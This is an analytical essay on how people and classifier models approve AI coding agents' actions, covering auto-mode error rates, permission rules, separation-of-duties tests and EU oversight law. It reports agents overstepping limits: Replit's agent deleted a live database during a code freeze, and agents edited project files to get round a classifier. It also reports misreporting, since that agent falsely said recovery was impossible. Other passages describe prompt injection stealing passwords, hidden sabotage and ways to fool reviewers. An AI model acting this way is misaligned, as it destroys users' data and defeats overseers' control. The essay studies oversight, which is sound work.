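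A user's consent can also appear broader than it was when one agent delegates to another. For example, a user asks for a tidy repository, and the main agent tells a helper to delete 14 named branches. In the helper's transcript, that instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so the user seems to have explicitly ordered the deletion. Anthropic therefore has the second model review the instruction at the handoff, when the model can still compare it with what the user wrote.

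### Permissions with no end date

Standing permissions usually have the widest scope. A developer tired of approving test runs might add the rule `Bash(python:*)`. Until someone removes it, this rule lets the agent run any command beginning with "python", and so in effect almost any command, without asking.

Anthropic reports that close to half of active command-line users had a shell rule of their own in June 2026, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

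That last figure counts sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. Some of them may work inside disposable virtual machines, where bypassing the checks is reasonable. The growth in rules is harder to dismiss. Users can stop an annoying prompt immediately by clicking "don't ask again", but the rule this creates causes no annoyance that would lead anyone to delete it later.

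Auto mode addresses part of the problem by ignoring the broadest rules, so the second model reviews the commands those rules would have let through. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. But auto mode does not change the settings file, so the broad rules take effect again when the user switches modes. A developer who switches to manual approval for closer control may therefore end up with no check on Python scripts, because the old rule suppresses the prompt and the second model no longer reviews commands.

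An expiry date would be a simple improvement. An air tasking order normally covers 24 hours, after which crews need a new one. A rule for Python could last for one day or one project, and before offering to renew it, the software could show the user what had run under it.

### An instruction that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database that its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to touch. Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent more than 100 hours building an application by describing what he wanted to the agent. He had declared a code freeze. SFist (2025) reports that in screenshots he posted, the agent acknowledged a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." The directive required the agent to propose changes and wait for approval, but it existed only as text.

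According to the company's own account, published by SaaStr, the agent kept changing code after eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles. It then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. SaaStr got the data back, and The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described how to restore an earlier version.

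Under the freeze, the agent was allowed to do almost nothing, but its execution authority was unchanged. It could write to the live database throughout, and SaaStr hadn't realized that the development and live versions of the application shared a database. SaaStr says that enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture," in which case a twelfth warning would not have enforced it any more than the first eleven did.

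One incident can't show how well written instructions usually work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word file of rules with a gate that blocked and logged forbidden requests. Three coding agents, with their permission prompts turned off, were given temptations such as a server address marked "do not use." In 90 steps behind the gate, agents attempted forbidden requests in five, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked them all. In 45 runs with no gate and a file of neutral text, forbidden requests reached the service in seven, although the service itself refused three of them.

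The attempts were too rare to show whether the rules helped, and because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rules at these boundaries without the gate. One agent's behavior hints that they helped. In all five runs without the rules, it used an access token it had found in the project. With the rules, that token never reached the service, though the gate blocked the agent's one attempt to use a different token.

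The rules also had an unintended effect. One required agents to add labels that stop a system from processing the same request twice, while another required them to do exactly what the task specified. On tasks that didn't specify the labels, OpenAI's Codex added them anyway, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores barely changed. A general instruction can therefore widen the scope of a particular job as well as narrow it.

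Replit responded to the deletion with both kinds of control. On July 20, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to automatically separate development and live databases, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. By September, Replit (2025) had also introduced a plan mode for working out tasks before the agent builds anything. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, which is reasonable because the mode restrains the agent only while the user stays in it.

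The database restriction is stronger because it doesn't depend on the agent's compliance. Replit now states that the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because if it removes a column from the development database, publishing the application applies the same change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could destroy data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval, so protecting the customer records again depends on someone reading the warning.

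## Who approves, and what makes the approver independent

Replit's warning protects the customer records only if the person reading it spots the problem. A second approver helps only if they catch problems the first one misses. An approver is *independent* if they don't make the same mistakes as the proposer or another checker.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, about 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If they always miss the same actions, 10% get past both, and the second checker only adds delay.

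Two people can easily share an error, as when one pilot knows a clearance only from the other's misreading of it, or when two officers check a target against the same outdated database. Checkers who never communicate can also fail together, because some cases are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 programs written separately to the same specification. Two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

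### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model replaces the human approver for most decisions. Anthropic sorts the agent's proposed actions into three tiers:

1. Reading and searching files runs immediately, as does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits inside the project directory also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control. A few protected files, such as the agent's own settings, are an exception.
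3. Everything else goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes shell commands, network requests and the launch of helper agents.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. If it flags an action, the same model rereads the same transcript in a second stage and reasons step by step. This cuts false alarms to 0.4%, but it raises the miss rate on a set of real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%, because the second stage sometimes clears actions that the first correctly flagged.

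Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because the agent might write that an action is safe since the user implicitly approved it earlier, and this could lead the classifier to allow it. The classifier missed more dangerous actions when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. It missed the fewest when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to give it the user's messages and the tool calls.

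When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, approving the next prompt turns auto mode back on. If no user is there to approve actions, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has a similar role at the edge of the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713. After the seven rejections, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user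 three times.

### Error rates on easy and hard cases

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Combined with the 0.4% false-alarm rate, it means the classifier's approval multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 0.17, compared with 0.89 for approval by Anthropic's human testers. But an employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which are the ones needed to show whether people and the classifier miss the same dangerous actions.

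The classifier blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands planted for the human testers, but it did much worse on requests written to be ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent in auto mode 128 maintenance tasks, such as canceling "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similarly named jobs the agent should leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorized actions and 80.2% of the authorized ones. The multiplier is 1.01, so on this workload an approval gave almost no information about whether an action was authorized.

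That result comes from a test that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and Ji and colleagues say their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. It also pools four kinds of task, which hides some skill. On job cancellation alone, the multiplier works out at 0.59.

More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for canceling a job or deleting stored data, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or data, and the classifier doesn't review edits inside the project. Anthropic's reasoning that users can review such edits later is sound for source code, but weaker when a project file controls a live system. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions among the 160 it did review.

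The same model probably both proposed and approved actions in this test. Ji and colleagues ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic said in March that the classifier ran on that model too. The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so in many sessions it uses a different model from the agent, though both models come from the same developer. If the agent runs on Sonnet 4.6, however, the classifier still does too.

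### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands allows a direct test of independence, because the classifier and the human testers judged the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the number that only one side caught, and the remaining counts can be found by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
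| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier can block a command, together they stop 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so having a person review every command adds about half a percentage point.

The people did badly overall, so they were unlikely to add much, but they added even less than their overall rate predicts. They blocked 13.6% of all the commands. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked the same share of the 116 commands it let through, or about 16, but they blocked only six. A shortfall that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 such experiments.

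The most likely explanation is that some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and the classifier. Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so outsiders can't check this. If so, a second check of the same text will tend to be weakest on the commands the first check missed.

Letting a person review and overrule the classifier's blocks could easily reduce protection. If reviewers behaved as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands, and detection would fall from 89.0% to 13.0%. The real drop should be smaller, because a person told that a safety check had just blocked a command would surely look harder than someone answering a routine prompt.

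### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious unrequested harm. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic checked.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, mainly because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and ten in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. These counts are invented, since Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The safety systems could well flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for instance because those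 sessions run longer.

The users weren't comparable either. Auto mode was not yet the default, and the people who chose it may have worked on different projects from those who didn't. The sample covered only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Some of the harm in "manual" sessions may also have come from commands that ran without a prompt under a standing permission.

A model graded the harm, and it may not be independent of the classifier. If the two share blind spots, the grader will miss some harmful actions the classifier allowed, and auto mode will look safer than it is. The 2.4% may still be accurate, but the planted commands are much better evidence that the classifier beats an inattentive person.

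### Different models, same mistake

A company could try to make the approver independent by buying the second model from a different developer. But models from different developers can still make similar errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters cuts the variance of the error by about 15% at a correlation of 0.77, and by about 53% at 0.2.

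*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found even more overlap among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models improve. None of these studies looked at permission decisions, and the models they tested are now old. But they suggest that models won't become independent of each other just by getting better.

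Two models can make the same mistake even if they reason differently. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used an OpenAI model as the planner and a small model from another developer as the reviewer, on three of the four kinds of job in Ji and colleagues' benchmark. One version of the reviewer received the user's words and the proposed command. The other also received the planner's stated goal and the specific words from the user that supposedly authorized the step.

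In the first round, the planner alone took an unauthorized action in 15 of 96 runs, compared with 10 when the reviewer saw only the command and two when it also saw the goal. Seeing the goal appeared to help, but the reviewer that saw it also let through far fewer actions overall, and many runs stalled because the requests used names for parts of the system that didn't match the system's own. Wang and colleagues added a sentence explaining those names and repeated all the runs.

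| Arrangement, 96 runs each | Runs that changed anything | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 35 | 14 |
| Reviewer sees the command and the goal | 37 | 18 |
| Reviewer sees only the command | 58 | 25 |

When requests were clearer, runs with either reviewer had no fewer unauthorized changes than runs without one, and the difference between the two reviewers could be due to chance. In every arrangement, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed something went wrong. All the errors came from requests for a whole range of objects, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx." The planner picked the wrong jobs, and the reviewer couldn't check whose jobs they were because it had no access to the system. In a related design, telling a model to decline when unsure made no difference, because a precise list with a genuine quotation from the user gave it no reason for doubt.

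So the reviewer needs its own source of facts at least as much as it needs to be a different model. This matters for plan approval too. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a monitor had to tell sabotaged coding work from honest work. The monitor scored 0.52 when shown only the plan and 0.96 when shown the finished code, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Claude Code's separate feature for deciding whether an agent has met its goal has the same weakness. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the evaluating model can't run commands or read files, and judges only what the agent has brought into the conversation. The handbook warns that a goal like "Finish the project" can pass on the agent's claim alone, whereas test results give the evaluator at least some output to judge.

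Anthropic has started giving the auto mode classifier facts that don't come from the agent. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. Before code leaves the machine, the classifier checks whether the destination is public. It also blocks certain sweeping deletions until the agent writes the exact path into the command.

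Some evidence suggests that this works. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

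### Four roles and a sandbox

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a stricter division of authority. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has passed, after checking the approval again, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so it makes the same decision on a given action whichever model proposed it.

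Jing assumed that the agent itself was hostile and wrote 313 test cases, including many forbidden actions disguised to get past the rules. The table covers the 117 disguised attacks that could have run.

| Arrangement | Attacks that got through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 | 98.3% |
| Simple rules applied to the command's text | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four roles plus a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

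The main result is a fall from 98.3% to 7.7%, or 90.6 percentage points. The sandbox accounts for 23.1 of those points, about a quarter. Jing acknowledges that crediting the whole drop to the separation of roles would overstate the effect of that separation.

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past the gate, or 75%, while the people in Anthropic's experiment stopped 5% of what got past the classifier. The gate checks what an action looks like and the sandbox restricts what it can touch, so a disguise that defeats one often doesn't defeat the other. The two experiments are too different for a strict comparison, but they suggest that anyone seeking independence should look for a different kind of check before a second opinion of the same kind.

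The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect, but the simulation hadn't predicted any of those five, so the close match between the percentages is partly luck. In one of the five, the real sandbox failed to stop a deletion on a different disk.

The sandbox also reduced usefulness by blocking 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), none of which the gate had refused. The gate permitted work in some places where the sandbox didn't, a mismatch that better configuration could presumably fix.

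Jing's figures count every request for human approval as granted, in case the agent answers its own request. Jing quotes an industry analysis, according to which a human can't approve their own request, but "Agents can, by routing through each other." Jing didn't test agents that collude. An auditor also needs a complete log, and in Jing's first version up to 31% of records were lost when eight processes wrote to the log at once.

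A program with fixed rules and a model seem to make different mistakes. The rules miss a forbidden command in unfamiliar wording that a model would recognize. A model can wrongly approve a command because of a phrase that sounds like permission, but such a phrase doesn't affect the rules. Using both is therefore promising, although Jing hasn't tested them together.

### The case for keeping people

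Even so, Anthropic doesn't recommend dropping the human approver altogether. In March it wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on "high-stakes infrastructure," and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. In August, in the announcement that reported the testers' results, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* sets a similar rule for the company's own staff, letting everyday actions run freely but stopping higher-risk ones for review.

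The 13.6% detection rate comes from testers who weren't working on their own projects, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this advice. Nobody has measured how often engineers catch a dangerous command aimed at a live system they run themselves. That rate is probably far higher, but the advice currently rests on that expectation.

Another engineer may also catch a command that the first misreads, whereas a classifier's blind spot affects every session that relies on it, and an attacker who finds a way through can use it again elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. They also warn that the reviewer is no defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

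The strongest reason to involve people is that only the user knows some of the missing facts. In Wang and colleagues' clarified runs, no arrangement made an unauthorized change when the user had named the exact object or asked for their own object on a particular ticket. A short question such as "Which of these 14 jobs do you want to cancel?" would make a vague request equally specific. The user would also know the answer, whereas a permission prompt requires them to find a fault in a command.

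Auto mode works slightly against this, since it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. That suits a long coding job in which mistakes are easy to undo. But before an agent deletes branches on a shared server, one question about the target would probably help more than a second reviewer who can't see who owns them.

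## Where the comparison with crews and commanders breaks down

An agent's user may be the only person who knows which jobs are theirs, but they often know far less about the system they are changing than a pilot knows about an aircraft. Such differences limit what people who supervise agents can learn from crews and commanders. The argument by analogy is that crews and commanders have found procedures that make approval work, and that these should also work for agent users because their position is similar. That similarity depends on seven premises.

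| Premise | Cockpit | Targeting | Person supervising agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers train and pass regular checks | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Actions come from a small, standard vocabulary | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Each approver handles few decisions at once | Usually | Not always | Depends on the number of agents |
| Several specialists prepare or check the proposal | Yes | Yes, if there is time | Rarely |
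| The proposer doesn't argue its case or take in hostile text | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Approvers answer for the outcome | Yes | In law, less clearly in practice | Sometimes |
| Reports of errors change procedures | Yes | Partly, and often in secret | Mainly through the agent's maker |

If the comparison wrongly assumes that users are trained as pilots are, the error weakens its remedies more than its warnings. Two trained pilots sharing one aircraft can miss a wrong entry, so an untrained user with three agents probably can too. But asking a second person to confirm the entry helps only if that person knows what a correct one looks like.

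### Training and recurrent checks

Under US airline rules, a captain needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes at least 1,500 hours of flying, and a separate rating for the type of aircraft. The standard rules then require a proficiency check every year, with another check or a simulator course in between. These sessions include emergencies, such as an engine failure on takeoff, that a pilot may never face in ordinary flying.

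In military targeting, the analysts who estimate collateral damage must be certified. The commanders who approve strikes have long careers behind them, but there seems to be no publicly known test, like a pilot's recurrent check, of whether they can spot a bad target.

People need no qualification to use agents, and many users are not engineers. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, half of the senior executives and 38% of the students said they used agents at work every day.

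Experienced programmers can also be out of their depth. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 regular users of coding agents, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. One had shipped a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit."

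### A vocabulary small enough to learn

*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) explains that people who supervise automation need to know its current state, what state should come next and what might prevent the change. Airlines put great effort into teaching pilots these sequences, and a cockpit display names the current mode. Both are feasible because an autopilot has a limited number of modes.

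Pilots still miss them, and Barshi, a NASA researcher and airline-rated pilot, thinks this probably contributed to the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. The crew apparently did not realize that their Boeing 747 was still holding a heading instead of following its programmed route. The plane strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

Strike proposals also have a fairly regular form, with a target, a weapon, a place and a time, but the evidence behind them varies much more, as Minab showed.

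A shell command can do almost anything a computer can do, so users can't learn everything it might do. A company can get some of the cockpit's simplicity by giving an agent only a few narrow tools, such as one that deletes a single named branch, but then the agent can't do jobs that nobody foresaw.

### Several agents and one approver

An airline crew makes many small checks, but both pilots look after the same aircraft. In a large campaign, a commander may have to approve proposals for many unrelated targets.

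Developers often start a second agent because they are waiting for the first. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organization who regularly ran several agents at once. Eight of them reported running three sessions, the most common arrangement, and the most each person had run at once ranged from three to eight. One also described handing small, separate tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud.

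If three agents each need a decision every five minutes, the user has to make one every 100 seconds on average, often about a different project each time. The user also can't read everything the agents write. Long and colleagues cite figures of 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second for a coding agent's output and about five for an adult's reading speed, so three agents writing continuously would produce text roughly 20 times as fast as their user could read it.

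The developers arranged windows so they could see every session at a glance, but they most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which is when an agent most needs a person. One developer couldn't remember what they had told an agent in another window.

Long and colleagues built a dashboard for supervising several agents, partly inspired by research on how pilots share information through cockpit instruments. It plans which tasks can run side by side, summarizes each session and highlights agents that need an answer. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A better dashboard may therefore let one person approve more work without making them better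 at judging it.

These developers were unusually heavy users. In the April survey, 69% of respondents described a single-agent setup, 17% used several specialized agents and 16% used overlapping or coordinated ones. But people with several agents were more likely to use them daily, so they probably account for a larger share of approvals than of users.

### Who prepares the proposal, and who argues for it

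A dispatcher works on a flight plan before it reaches the crew, and analysts, weapons specialists and lawyers examine a planned target. The premise that people have examined a proposal before it arrives is becoming weaker in aviation too. Barshi says dispatchers increasingly rely on machine-learning programs whose reasoning they mostly can't see.

Developers often prepare a plan with the agent that will carry it out, so the agent proposing the plan is also their main adviser. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several developers then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, but Oota and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that it is. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two models can easily make the same mistake.

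An agent can write a fluent justification for anything it proposes, whereas the flight management computer just shows a line on a map. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons perhaps 10% of the time, and so confident that it was hard to tell when. People also argue for their proposals. A copilot may press for a shortcut, and an analyst may be attached to a target after spending a month on it. But a commander can learn an analyst's habits over years, while an agent's model may change with the next update.

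Minimal review may be a bigger problem than persuasion. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Minimal review accounted for 67% of the failures and a plausible cover story for 22%. Withholding the agent's prose from the approver, as Anthropic does with its classifier, would address only the failures caused by a cover story.

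Hostile input exists in all three settings. Armies build decoys, and airliners near war zones have received false GPS signals. Both give analysts or crews false information. Hostile text can also change what an AI agent is trying to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, describes how instructions hidden in a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's passwords and code. After an attack like this, the approver is reviewing a proposal that serves the attacker, from an agent they had good reason to trust an hour earlier.

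### Who answers for the outcome

US aviation rules make the captain directly responsible for the flight and give them the final say over it, and the captain is on board. A commander is legally responsible for a strike but is usually far from it. After the Minab strike, the government went months without directly accepting blame.

How closely users check an agent's work depends on who will rely on the result. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they approved every line, because their coworkers make decisions that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, which seems reasonable if nobody else depends on them.

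Making a person responsible for an agent's work does little good if they can't refuse to approve it. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva says companies often put a person "in the loop" without giving them real authority. He wants a named person who can halt the work without being penalized. An employee with ten agents and a deadline may be held responsible for every mistake but have no time to look for them.

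### What happens after a mistake

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared it for the approach, and the crew took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

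In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has since collected more than two million reports. Pilots, controllers and others describe their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally won't penalize an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system can therefore collect reports of near misses that would otherwise go unrecorded.

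Armed forces investigate their errors too, but outsiders often can't tell what changed as a result. A developer who mistakenly approves the deletion of some branches and then restores them from a backup has little reason to tell anyone.

Agent makers could learn faster than the aviation industry does. Their software can record approvals as they happen, with users' permission, and an update can reach most users within days. The aircraft that crashed near Cali had not yet received a software change that Boeing had already developed. But agent makers decide what to publish about their own products, whereas NASA, which collects pilots' safety reports, neither sells airliners nor punishes pilots.

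### What software makes easier

An agent can often rehearse an action on a copy of the system it will change. For example, it can delete the branches in a copy of the repository first and show the user which 14 disappeared. Pilots practice in simulators, but they can't fly tonight's approach on an exact copy of tonight's aircraft and weather. A rehearsal like the agent's would have helped Olson and Sarter's pilots, who had to predict what their automation would do. However, the rehearsal is less reliable where the copy differs from the real system, and it can't show how a customer will react to an email.

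Many of an agent's actions are also easy to undo. Suppose 190 of the 200 actions an agent takes in an eight-hour day are reversible and run without approval. The user then makes ten decisions instead of 200, or one every 48 minutes, which leaves time to examine each. But someone still has to notice the mistakes among the other 190 before more work builds on them. Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found this checking tiring because they felt they had to review the code again each time the agent fixed something.

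Separate branches and working copies let agents work in parallel without overwriting each other's files. Of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed, 11 divided work to avoid such conflicts. One developer found that when tasks overlapped, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.

Software can keep a much better record of the approver's actions, as well as the agent's. On the flight deck, Berman had little evidence beyond the direction of pilots' heads. An approval screen can log whether the user opened the list of branches and how many seconds passed before they clicked. The log can't show whether they understood the list, but planted test items give some indication.

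Such tests take little effort to run. Anthropic's required changing only the text of one prompt, while the NASA study required an observer in the cockpit. If the approver is a model, its maker can rerun the same recorded cases after every revision, as long as the cases are kept out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn the answers.

### What Article 14 requires of an overseer

European law sets out what a human overseer should be able to do, but only for AI systems it classes as *high-risk*, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. A general coding agent is normally outside that class. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class. An agent that ranks applicants would therefore be high-risk even if a recruiter approved every rejection.

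The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight. Companies that supply a high-risk system, called providers, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate." The table applies these to a typical coding agent user as an illustration.

| Ability | Typical user of a coding agent |
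|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Partly; few watch it closely |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Often, but this may change little |
| Interpret its output correctly | Less likely in an unfamiliar language or system |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Refusing is easy; reversing depends on the action |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping is easy; the state may not be safe |

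Monitoring is a weak point because the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent work. Awareness is also a weak standard, since one developer, working with an unfamiliar library, readily agreed that they had to trust the model and kept trusting it. Stopping an agent can also cause problems if it is halfway through restructuring a database.

So a typical user could refuse a proposal and stop the agent but would struggle to make an informed refusal. That would not necessarily put the user in breach, because Article 14 governs the design of the system, and the duty to find a suitable overseer falls on the deployer, usually the organization using it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it sets no exam or minimum experience. According to the privacy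 professionals' association IAPP, companies often point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A system already on the market by its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support it.

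*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every agent action to a human would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. It may not satisfy even the letter, which requires *effective* oversight, because an approver who catches one dangerous command in seven is hard to call effective. But the article gives no acceptable miss rate, so a company can't tell in advance what would count as effective. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a draft European standard meant to put the oversight rules into practice, which might settle some of this.

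*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight exercised in advance can be compatible with Article 14. But plan approval probably can't be the only form of oversight, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system during use and interrupt it.

The article's closest parallel to the cockpit is its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this requirement for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

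### Are targeting and aviation too different from each other?

Targeting and aviation may have too little in common to yield a shared lesson. Commanders try to destroy things and face an enemy who hides, whereas pilots try to avoid harm and work with controllers who want to help. In targeting, the approver also usually outranks the proposer, rather than the two checking each other as pilots do.

Flight decks, military targeting and agent workflows do share a structure. In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), a record of a workshop on drones, the engineer Mary Cummings describes *human supervisory control*, in which a person carries out a task through a computer. The term covers a pilot entering a route, an officer ordering a strike through Maven and a developer approving an agent's command. If approvers overlook the same sort of error in such different settings,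 the cause is unlikely to be specific to any one of them.

The experiments with students and developers are better evidence for a common cause than Cali and Minab are, because anyone who collects famous failures from two fields will find some that look alike. This reply also can't settle questions on which the fields disagree. Commanders send the riskiest strikes up to a more senior person, while pilots follow a collision warning without asking anyone, and each rule suits its own setting.

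Cummings also warns against assigning a whole system one level of automation, since the level varies between functions and phases of flight. Comparisons with whole professions have the same problem. An agent's edit to a source file is a bit like a new altitude entered on the autopilot panel, which both pilots can see and correct. Deleting a colleague's only copy of a branch is more like approving a strike, because the important facts may be in somebody else's records and nobody can undo either action.
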